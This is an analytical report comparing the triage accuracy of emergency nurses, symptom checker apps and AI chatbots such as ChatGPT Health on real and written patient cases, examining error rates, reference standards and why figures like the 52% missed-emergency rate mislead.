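Triage was less accurate for children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), by the same research group, covers 1,016,816 visits. Nurses triaged 34.1% of the children correctly, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. The medical news site MDedge quotes the researchers describing the index's sensitivity for critically ill children as poor. Some of the extra overtriage may arise because children often have fewer tests than adults, so a child at level 3 is more likely to use fewer than the two resources expected at that level.

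Both studies used version 4 of the index. Version 5, which the 2023 handbook describes, puts more weight on abnormal vital signs, and its error rates may differ.

### Is resource use a fair test of urgency?

The number of tests a patient has doesn't measure how quickly he needed to be seen. If the man with asthma had arrived struggling for breath, level 2 would have been a sensible choice. But if a nebuliser settled his breathing and he went home with tablets, the rules would count him as overtriaged because he used only one resource.

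Gaps in the records also make some correct decisions look like errors. The index counts stitching a cut as one resource, so a patient who needs only stitches belongs at level 4. Sax and colleagues left stitching out because the hospital records did not show it reliably. Their rules would therefore count a nurse's correct choice of level 4 for such a patient as overtriage.

In other cases the rules are lenient. A level 2 patient who has a blood test and an X-ray counts as correctly triaged even if she never needs a critical intervention. The study's totals imply that only about one in nine patients at levels 1 and 2 had a critical intervention. This leniency is reasonable because otherwise someone with crushing chest pain would count as overtriaged if the tests came back clear.

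The rules may also miss overtriage because triage affects what doctors do next. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (2018), cite evidence that the triage level influences how many resources doctors use and whether they admit the patient. If a doctor orders a second test because the nurse chose level 3, the nurse's choice looks correct afterwards.

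Mental health visits show how poorly a proxy can measure urgency. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied behavioural health visits by children aged 5 to 17 at 15 American emergency departments. Of the 74,564 visits with complete data, 57.1% were overtriaged and 8.5% were undertriaged. The researchers judged this by vital signs, consciousness and pain as well as resources. They counted a child triaged at level 2 as overtriaged if all of these were reassuring and staff gave no emergency medication.

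But the handbook tells nurses to put suicidal patients at level 2, and 83.5% of the children were at that level. A calm, physically healthy teenager who had planned suicide could count as overtriaged even if the hospital admitted them that night. Hospitals admitted or kept for observation about half the children at levels 1 and 2. So the 57.1% overtriage rate doesn't mean that more than half of these children could safely have waited.

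Judging triage by a different standard gives a different balance of errors. At the Brazilian hospital that Hinson and colleagues studied, the treating doctor entered a second triage level at the end of each visit, knowing what had happened. The researchers grouped the levels into high, moderate and low, and compared the doctor's level with the original for 96,071 adult visits. Their percentages work out to about 8.8% undertriage and 8.3% overtriage, whereas in California overtriage was almost nine times as common as undertriage.

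The hospitals and patients also differed, so the standard may not explain the whole gap. The doctors in Brazil were applying the same index, so they also took resource use into account. Still, patients there whom the nurses had undertriaged were more likely to be admitted to hospital or have a critical outcome than correctly triaged patients at the same level, so the standard did identify sicker people.

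Checks of individual records suggest that the Californian undertriage labels are more reliable than the overtriage labels. In the 2023 study, clinicians who did not know how the rules had classified each record reached the same classification for 96% of 200 records. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, applied the rules to patients with three dangerous conditions and had two doctors review 50 records. The doctors agreed with more than 95% of the undertriage and correct labels, but with fewer than half of the overtriage labels.

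Many of the disputed patients were at level 1 but were admitted or transferred to another hospital before they received a critical intervention in the emergency department. Ambulance crews had already diagnosed some of them with heart attacks, and level 1 was right. Such patients are rare, so this review doesn't show that half of the 28.9% is false. The figure is best read as how often patients used fewer resources than their triage level implied. The 65.9% sensitivity is a better measure of urgency, because it depends on treatments that doctors seldom give to patients who could have waited hours.

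### Deaths and intensive care as the standard

Reviews of triage scales usually look at who died or went to intensive care rather than at resource counts. Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, compared the Emergency Severity Index with the Manchester and Canadian scales, counting the top two levels as urgent. Of the patients who went to intensive care, nurses had put 58% to 88% of adults and 71% to 93% of children in those two levels, depending on the study. Of the patients who went home, nurses had put 64% to 98% of adults and 69% to 96% of children in lower levels.

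The results varied too much for the reviewers to combine, and no scale was clearly best. In one direct comparison, the Manchester system undertriaged 8.3% of patients and the Emergency Severity Index 13.5%, but the Manchester system overtriaged more. Choosing between the two scales apparently meant trading one kind of error for the other.

*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 27 studies of adults. Pooled sensitivity was about 82% for both deaths and intensive care. Pooled specificity was 70.5% for deaths and 81.7% for intensive care. In individual studies, sensitivity for deaths ranged from 46% to 100%.

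The pooled 82% and the 65.9% from California measure different groups, so they need not conflict. The Californian figure includes people who needed an emergency drug but may never have gone to intensive care. Among the Californian patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within the hour, nurses assigned 86% to level 1 or 2, close to the pooled result. Nurses seem to recognise the most severely ill patients more reliably than those who are somewhat less ill.

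Admission to intensive care also has faults as a standard for judging triage. The Emergency Nurses Association notes that some level 1 patients, such as people with a severe allergic reaction, recover after treatment and go home from the emergency department. A study that used this standard would count them as overtriaged.

### Which patients nurses undertriage more often

In the Californian adult data, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of white patients. After adjusting for age, other illnesses, vital signs, the hospital and other factors, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Black men had a 41% higher risk of undertriage than white women. The risk of undertriage was also about 30% higher for people taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs and 37% higher for people who had recently been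 in intensive care.

The evidence on age conflicts. Californians aged 80 or over had a 34% lower adjusted risk of undertriage than those under 30, but Hinson and colleagues found that Brazilian patients aged 70 or over had higher odds of it than young adults. Part of the disagreement may be because the Californian analysis adjusted for chronic illness, which is more common in old age.

More recent work finds racial, ethnic and language gaps in undertriage among children. *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, from the emergency medicine site ALiEM, gives adjusted results for the behavioural health visits that Hoffmann and colleagues studied. The odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for white children. They were 31% higher for families who preferred Spanish than for those who preferred English. ALiEM reports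 that the researchers see bias and too little use of professional interpreters as likely causes.

Judging triage by later care could distort these comparisons. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients than for white patients with the same illness, the rules will classify some correct triage levels as overtriage and miss some undertriage. The real gap in undertriage could then be wider than reported. A chatbot could pick up similar biases from how people write, so its errors also need to be counted separately for each patient group.

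### Why overtriage matters less inside the building

A nurse who rates a patient as too urgent can usually correct the mistake quickly, because the patient is nearby and she or a colleague can look at him again. Wandl and colleagues point out that staff can easily move a high-risk patient to a lower level after a simple test, such as a heart tracing. But a person wrongly sent to hospital by a chatbot has to travel there, wait and perhaps pay before anyone can tell him that he could have stayed at home.

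In Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity*, Dana Sax says that overestimating a patient's severity is better than underestimating it, but still slows care and can waste resources. If nurses rate too many people as urgent, they can no longer use the levels to decide whom to treat first. In California, 61.4% of adult patients were at level 3.

Undertriage is also less dangerous in a hospital than at home. Sax and colleagues (2025) measured the delays for 5,929 adults who had a major heart attack, bleeding around the brain or a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of them. The times below are adjusted medians in minutes from arrival. The medication times include only patients who received medication.

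| Condition | Event | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | Scan ordered | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Bleeding around the brain | Blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Torn aorta | Scan ordered | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Torn aorta | Beta blocker ordered | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Torn aorta | Left the department | 295 | 359 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the two medication delays.) For heart attacks, the delay in ordering the key tests was less than a minute, because nurses at these hospitals follow a protocol for rapid heart tracings that doesn't depend on the triage level. The study excludes people who died before diagnosis and those whose condition the department missed altogether, so it may not include the worst delays.

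The same mistake in advice given at home could delay care all night. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that 0.5% to 2% of patients with a tear in the part of the aorta nearest the heart die in each hour after symptoms begin. If those rates held steady, about 0.5% to 2% of such patients would die during the extra hour or so that undertriaged patients spent in the department, and about 5% to 18% would die during ten hours at home.

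A chatbot with the nurses' 66% or even 86% sensitivity could therefore do far more harm than they do, because nobody would be watching the people it missed. Its overtriage would also be harder to correct. The nurses overtriaged almost nine patients for each one they undertriaged, but that ratio depends on the patient being present, so it can't serve as a target for advice given at home.

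## How often symptom checkers get it wrong

Symptom checkers, like chatbots, mostly advise people who are at home. In 2020, researchers tested 17 checkers on written cases, and the checkers failed to recommend emergency care for 43% of the emergencies. Five years earlier, a similar group had missed only 21% of the same emergencies, but had also recommended hospital needlessly much more often.

### From questions to a recommendation

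Many checkers follow fixed rules. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) describes one that most Swedish regions use alongside the national telephone line. The user picks a main complaint and answers questions, and each answer determines which question comes next. The software then applies rules based on the telephone line's protocol and assigns one of five levels, from immediate assessment to waiting at home.

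One of its rules concerns children who are unusually thirsty or urinate a lot, which can be a sign of diabetes. Under the telephone protocol, someone should assess the child within a few hours. The checker's developers deliberately extended this to 24 hours if the user reports no confusion, headache, vomiting, tiredness, weight loss, stomach pain or breath that smells of acetone. In a rule-based checker, people decide in advance how cautious to be about each complaint.

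Symptom checkers also need a rule for when the user doesn't know the answer to a question. The Swiss checker in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024) covers 125 complaints, each with its own list of warning signs. If a user answers "unclear" to five or more questions, the checker gives no tailored advice and tells the user to consult a doctor immediately.

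Other checkers work with probabilities. According to *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, the Ada app uses a Bayesian network built from published clinical studies and expert knowledge. Such a network stores how common each illness is and how often it causes each symptom, and updates the probability of each illness after every answer.

Suppose that 2% of users with chest pain are having a heart attack, and that sweating is four times as common among them as among the others. If a user reports sweating, the odds of a heart attack rise from 2:98 to 8:98, a probability of about 7.5%. The developers still have to choose a referral threshold, the probability of an emergency above which the advice is to seek emergency care. The report of sweating would change the advice if the threshold were 5%, but not if it were 10%.

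### The same 45 cases in 2015 and 2020

Semigran, Linder and colleagues carried out the first broad test in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015). They tried 23 checkers on 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources. Fifteen vignettes were emergencies, 15 needed a doctor less urgently and 15 needed only self-care. Fifteen of the checkers gave triage advice, and it was correct 57% of the time.

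The checkers were most accurate on the most urgent cases. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracy of 80% for emergencies and 55% for less urgent cases. Accuracy was only 33% for self-care cases, according to Rapaport's *Online symptom-checkers are often wrong*. Four of the 15 checkers never recommended self-care, and one of them, iTriage, always recommended emergency care.

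Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015) described the checkers as roughly equivalent to the telephone triage lines of primary care practices. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for that comparison because the two make different kinds of errors. Derkx and colleagues tested Dutch call handlers, who were right in 58% of calls, almost the same share as the checkers. Nearly all of the call handlers' errors were undertriage, whereas most of the checkers' errors were overtriage.

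In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with the same vignettes and 22 checkers. Only eight of the original 15 were still available. The table covers the checkers that could recommend self-care, 11 in 2015 and 17 in 2020.

| | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level (median checker) | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 79% | 57% |
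| Other cases sent to emergency care | 25% | 8% |
| Self-care cases sent to any professional | 54% | 54% |
| Overtriage errors for each undertriage error | 2.82 | 1.11 |

The 2020 checkers were less cautious but no better at telling emergencies from other cases. A checker that was better at telling them apart could send fewer people to hospital needlessly without missing more emergencies. The table instead shows fewer needless referrals and more missed emergencies, which is the pattern that raising the referral threshold produces.

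Signal detection theory has a measure that separates the two, called d′ ("d-prime"). It is the sum of sensitivity and specificity after each is converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the scores of emergencies and of other cases follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged, and only better discrimination raises it. At best, discrimination hardly changed between 2015 and 2020. The pooled counts behind the table give a d′ of about 1.5 in 2015 and 1.6 in 2020. The median sensitivity of all the checkers fell from 85.7% to 51.9% while the median specificity rose from 82.1% to 93.3%, which gives a drop in d′ from 2.0 to 1.5.

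The trade might still have been worthwhile, depending on how bad each error is. Among a thousand users, 50 of them with emergencies, checkers with the pooled 2015 rates would miss about 10 emergencies and send 238 other people to emergency care. With the 2020 rates, they would miss about 21 and send 76, which is 11 more missed emergencies and 162 fewer needless emergency visits. The change didn't reduce the share of self-care cases sent to a professional, though, because more of those people were told to see an ordinary doctor instead of going to emergency care.

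Many of the errors occurred even though the checker had listed the correct illness first. In both years, the triage advice in these cases was wrong about 38% of the time. Overtriage accounted for 52 of the 57 errors in 2015 but only 46 of the 88 in 2020, so the newer checkers were more likely than the 2015 ones to give advice that was not urgent enough in these cases.

A change in scoring may explain a little of the shift. Three of the 2020 checkers gave separate advice for each possible illness. Schmieding and colleagues used the advice for the illness listed first, whereas the 2015 team had used the most urgent advice. But a separate Australian test from 2020 found a similar pattern, with a median sensitivity of 61.5% and a median specificity of 95.5%.

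### Why accuracy ranges from 11.5% to 90%

Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies, 14 of which tested symptom checkers. The checkers' accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between products, since accuracy still ranged from 33% to 78% when Semigran and colleagues gave all the checkers the same cases. But Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another, so the way researchers test a checker must matter too.

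The 11.5% comes from a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues that used six levels of urgency, while most studies used three. More levels create more ways to be slightly wrong. Kopka and colleagues report the study's average accuracy as 25.9%, but Wallace and colleagues list it as 90.1%, the highest figure in their review.

The higher figure is apparently the share of advice that Gilbert and colleagues considered safe. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (Liu, Kaila and Koskela, 2024) cites 90.1% as a safety rate and explains that safe advice can be at most one level less urgent than the correct level. The Gilbert study therefore supplies the lowest average in one review and the highest in the other.

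The 90.0% at the top of Kopka and colleagues' range belongs to Doctorlink, which only one study tested. Accuracy also varies with the type of complaint. On written cases of eye disease, the WebMD checker got 39% of the emergencies and 88% of the non-urgent cases right, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen* (Kopka, 2026), a talk on comparing triage systems, lists six things that affect measured accuracy: the cases, the person who types them in, the reference standard, the number of urgency levels, the setting and the metric. A checker's accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing these.

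### Cases in patients' own words

Most later studies copied the procedure of the 2015 test, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026), and several reused its vignettes. One vignette describes a man with a painful, swollen eye and includes the fact that the rest of his physical examination is normal, which someone at home would not know. Clinicians who write vignettes also tend to know which symptoms matter, and textbook cases are usually clearer than patients' own descriptions.

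Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, took their cases from a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms and doctors reply. They drew posts at random from a two-week collection, rejecting those from people who had already seen a doctor or gave details such as blood values. They stopped at 45 cases, with roughly the mix of complaints that people bring to symptom checkers. They corrected typing errors and converted units but otherwise kept the patients' wording. Two doctors decided the correct triage level for each case, and two students without medical training entered the cases into 12 checkers.

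| Cases | Accuracy on the 2015 vignettes | Accuracy on patients' posts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| Emergency | 54.4% | 75.0% |
| Non-emergency | 60.6% | 76.4% |
| Self-care | 31.7% | 46.8% |

The checkers' ranking changed too. When scores were adjusted for the difficulty of the cases each checker could handle, Drugs.com fell from first to seventh and Everyday Health rose from eleventh to third. A health service that relied on scores from the old vignettes could therefore choose the wrong checker for its patients.

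The 19-point rise in overall accuracy probably overstates how well checkers do with real users. When the two students got different results, the researchers counted the case as correct if either result was right, whereas only one person had entered the older vignettes. The mix of cases also changed. Judging from the published percentages, the new set had two emergencies, 30 non-emergency cases and 13 self-care cases, instead of 15 of each. If accuracy at each level had stayed the same, the new mix would have raised overall accuracy only to about 52%. Easier cases, the patients' wording and the more generous scoring could all have contributed to the rest of the rise.

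The 75% figure for emergencies comes from just two cases, each entered into 12 checkers, so it is almost useless for estimating how often checkers miss emergencies in ordinary use. Having so few emergencies is hard to avoid in a small, realistic sample.

Who typed in the cases also affected the direction of the errors. About 53% of the checkers' errors on the new cases were overtriage when one student typed, compared with 74% when the other did. A developer who adjusted a checker's caution after testing it with one typist might be correcting for that person's habits.

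In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) offer a way to include rare emergencies while keeping the mix of cases realistic. They sampled 50,000 of the 3.2 million triage assessments that a German urgent care service made in a year, and used software to group similar ones. They produced one vignette for each of 514 groups, keeping even small groups if every case in them was an emergency. Each vignette is weighted by the size of its group, so a tester can estimate how many patients an error would affect. Doctors still need to review the vignettes before anyone uses them to test a checker.

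### Checkers against nurses and doctors

*Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies and concluded that algorithms tended to give more cautious advice than health professionals. In one Dutch study, a web-based system told 85% of users to visit a doctor, including people whose symptoms were suitable for self-care. Other results were less clear. For patients with abdominal pain, three checkers recommended more urgent care than the physician in 39% of cases and less urgent care in 30%. In English pilots, online systems recommended self-care more often than the NHS 111 telephone line did (18% of users compared with 14%), although the online users may have been less ill.

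Chambers and colleagues rated the evidence on triage accuracy as inconsistent. Their search ended in 2018, before the 2020 results that showed less caution. They found no sign that symptom checkers were less safe than professionals, but most of the studies were too small and short to detect rare harm.

In three later studies, real patients entered their own symptoms. The German study, *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, compared Ada with the Manchester Triage System. Liu and colleagues cite its overtriage rate, shown below.

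| Checker | Patients | Reference standard | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaolo, Finland | 877 at primary care centres | Triage nurse | 17% | 29% |
| Ada, Germany | 378 at an emergency department | Manchester triage | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| SMASS, Switzerland | 2,543 at an emergency centre | Panel physician | 8.3% | 17.7% |

All three checkers overtriaged more often than they undertriaged, which fits the conclusion of Chambers and colleagues. The studies differ too much in their patients and standards to rank the checkers.

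The Finnish study is the most direct comparison with a nurse. Patients answered the Omaolo symptom checker's questions, and a nurse then assessed them without seeing the result. The checker and the nurse chose the same level for 53.7% of patients. Liu and colleagues still call 97.6% of the assessments safe, because they counted advice as potentially unsafe only if the nurse thought the case urgent and the checker did not. There were 21 such patients, or 2.4% of the total but about 6% of the 344 whom the nurse judged to need urgent treatment.

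A review group found no danger in any of the 21 cases, but several of its members worked on the checker. The study also reports a sensitivity of 62.6% and a specificity of 69.2%, but these are inconsistent with its predictive values, so the counts of agreement and error are more useful.

Any mistake by the Finnish nurse would count as an error by the checker. Even so, the results don't suggest that Omaolo's extra caution made it safer. It undertriaged and overtriaged more often than Copenhagen's telephone nurses (10.3% and 23%). This is only a rough comparison because the scales and patients differ. But a checker that really made both errors more often would need to get better at telling urgent cases from less urgent ones, rather than just use a different threshold.

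Meer and colleagues examined whether undertriage by the Swiss checker was dangerous. One physician from a first panel set an acceptable range of levels for each patient, and the checker's advice fell below that range for 210 people. After two more physicians reviewed these cases, 50 remained. A final panel of five then considered the risk to life or health. The five never unanimously judged harm likely, but a majority did in four cases. Meer heads the company that makes the checker, though an independent statistician analysed the data.

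The low rate of dangerous undertriage is less impressive because the checker was so cautious. It advised about 68% of these patients to seek treatment immediately and only 3% to look after themselves. These patients had already come to an emergency centre, so most of them may have needed prompt care, but the same settings could produce far more overtriage among people at home.

The sickest patients are also missing from these studies. Meer and colleagues excluded people who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, and the German study included only the three least urgent Manchester categories. A newer Turkish study, *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (Önler, Serin and Caglar, 2026), included 2,274 patients, but only those with stable circulation. These exclusions are sensible, because patients in immediate danger shouldn't have to fill in a questionnaire,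 but they mean the undertriage rates don't measure how often a checker would miss the worst emergencies.

Ilicki and colleagues studied those emergencies by turning 69 reports of dangerous errors in Swedish telephone triage into vignettes, which seven physicians entered into the rule-based checker described above. In the 390 trials analysed, the checker chose the correct triage level in 91% and too low a level in 6%.

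This test doesn't show that the checker is safer than a telephone nurse. The researchers, who came from the company that makes the checker, selected cases that the telephone service had got wrong, and a checker could avoid those errors while making others. They also took the correct level from the protocol that the checker's rules are based on, so the test mainly measured whether the software followed that protocol. Almost three-quarters of the vignettes called for immediate assessment and none for self-care, which left little room for overtriage.

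The researchers discarded 58 trials, about 13% of those with usable vignettes, because the physician entering the symptoms had mistakenly left one out or added one. In every discarded trial, the checker's advice was right for the symptoms entered, but a real patient who made the same mistake could have received the wrong advice.

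## How often AI chatbots get it wrong on written cases

In a widely reported test, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health failed to recommend the emergency department in 52% of its answers to emergency cases. Symptom checkers missed 43% in 2020. But the 52% comes from cases of two illnesses. Other researchers gave the same cases to six other AI models and found miss rates from 17% to 50%, depending on how they worded the message and what form of answer they asked for.

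### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it between 9 and 11 January. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it every day, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI's notice that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment".

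The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and sex and including or leaving out two remarks. One remark was somebody's opinion of the symptoms, and the other was about an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance.

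The messages looked more like exam questions than what a patient would type. Each listed the symptoms and history under headings, with instructions to rely only on the information in the message and to reply with a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

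For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted only one level as correct. The table shows the 480 answers to those vignettes.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
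| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

Overall, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 9.0% of these cases and overtriaged 24.8%. (Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that it undertriaged more than half of the cases, but that is true only of the emergencies.) It tended to err towards the middle of the scale. Making it more cautious about everything would catch more emergencies but send even more home-care patients to a doctor. To reduce both errors, it would have to recommend the emergency department more readily and an appointment less readily.

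### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The supplement from Ramaswamy and colleagues breaks down the emergencies by illness:

| Emergency | Version | Answers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | Both | 0 of 128 |

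The 52% figure comes from 33 misses in 64 answers, and 28 of the 33 misses were on asthma. In every miss, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four doses from an inhaler. In the version with test results, the patient could breathe out at only about 62% of their best speed and had slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood. The researchers consider this a sign of impending respiratory failure. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but gave more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It also recognised the ketoacidosis, but in some answers it called that patient's normal potassium and kidney results reassuring.

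The researchers added the textbook emergencies in the last row of the table after a reviewer worried that a major claim rested on so few emergency vignettes, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). They tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a torn aorta) on 27 January, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model. ChatGPT Health got all 128 right. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini also recommended hospital for all five emergencies, including an ectopic pregnancy and a case of sepsis.

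If the six illnesses are weighted equally, the miss rate falls from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose the illnesses. The pattern of misses is more informative than the rate, as ChatGPT Health recognised dramatic emergencies but usually missed asthma in a patient who was getting worse and could still talk normally. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is progressing. That is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from the asthma cases, since ChatGPT Health caught 27 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases.

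The miss rate also depends on which answers the physicians accepted. For 12 other scenarios, they accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. These scenarios included suspected appendicitis and black stools in a patient who regularly took anti-inflammatory painkillers. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time, and none of those answers counted as a miss. The physicians would have recorded many more misses if they had required the emergency department in these scenarios, and only five if they had let the asthma patient wait a day.

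ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in about 8.5% of its answers to the non-emergencies in the first table, close to the 8% for the symptom checkers of 2020. Those checkers caught 57% of emergencies, most of them textbook cases. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the original emergencies, but 83% when the textbook ones are included. It may therefore be better than the checkers at telling emergencies from other cases, though the two tests used different vignettes. Many of its false alarms were understandable. Of the 35 answers that sent someone to the emergency department instead of a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, 22 were about sudden weakness on one side of the face, a well-known sign of stroke. The patient in that scenario had Bell's palsy, which is less urgent.

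### Home-care cases without test results

The overtriage figure of 64.8% comes from four scenarios: a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health overtriaged 34.4% of these cases when it had test results and 95.3% when it did not. It mostly recommended an ordinary appointment and never the emergency department.

The sore throat case shows why test results made such a difference. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, all 16 answers recommended home care. Without the test, 13 of the 16 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and some said the patient should be checked for strep.

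Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the correct level stayed the same when the researchers removed the test results. But for some of these patients, normal results are part of why home care is safe. A person who sees blood in their urine and has had no tests may have good reason to see a doctor. So the 95.3% probably overstates how much of this advice was wrong. It is still the more relevant figure for everyday use, because most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have no test results.

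### Remarks from friends and other influences

According to the study's abstract, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted when family or friends minimised the symptoms. However, the remarks in the test included false alarm as well as false reassurance, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious.

In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, these remarks raised the share of answers that shifted to a different level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Eight shifts happened without a remark, and 30 of the other 32 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. In the urgent and emergency vignettes with only one correct level, undertriage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), but the difference could easily be chance.

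The test therefore gives little evidence that a friend's reassuring remark makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies. Other models may be more affected. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the ketoacidosis case without test results, it recommended the emergency department in all eight variants without a remark, but in only one of the eight with a remark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16.

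Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex or obstacles to care, but the study was too small to rule out a difference between Black and white patients. Undertriage could have been anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common for Black patients than for white patients. The chatbot's stated confidence did not help identify errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the gap disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette.

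ChatGPT Health is also meant to show suicidal users a banner that links to a crisis line. In a test on 14 vignettes, the banner appeared for only four. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results.

The banner appeared unpredictably, in 16 of 96 answers about patients who had thought of a method (17%) and in 25 of 128 answers about the others (20%). These shares are too similar to support the claim, which Mount Sinai quotes from one of the researchers, that the alerts were inverted relative to clinical risk.

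An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse that the company welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson added that the model is continuously updated. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that real users leave out symptoms, so the chatbot is unlikely to do better in real use. But in an ordinary conversation, a chatbot can ask about omitted symptoms, which the test did not allow.

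### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran only the basic variant of each of the 60 vignettes on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To see how much the format mattered, they also rewrote each vignette as a patient might have written it, keeping all the facts. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

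| Message | Answer | Correct in all 60 cases | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but emergency undertriage was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. The last column again covers only asthma and ketoacidosis. When the models had to answer with a letter, they sent every patient to the emergency department except the asthma patient without test results, whom they usually undertriaged.

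The 16.7% isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%, which covers all 16 variants of each vignette. On the basic variants alone, ChatGPT Health missed one of four emergencies. But that result overstates its accuracy, because it got only the basic variant right out of the 16 for the asthma case without test results.

In the asthma case with test results, the six models recommended the emergency department in all 12 answers to the original message, while ChatGPT Health recommended it in 3 of 16. ChatGPT Health also missed the basic variant. The format was the same, so it alone can't explain that failure. The study log lists the model behind ChatGPT Health as a version of GPT-5 mini, and a stronger model might have done better.

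### Why "be seen today" counted as a miss

The models' typical prose advice to the asthma patient without test results was to go to urgent care or the emergency department within hours. This falls between the two most urgent levels of the scale, and the two AI judges that scored the prose usually picked the less urgent one. All 48 scores that counted as undertriage in the patient's wording were "within 24 to 48 hours".

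A finer scale, like that of the Japanese telephone protocols, would have distinguished between these answers. On the four-level scale, the choice of level was sometimes arbitrary. Of six prose answers about the ketoacidosis patient without test results, one judge scored one as an emergency referral and the other scored five.

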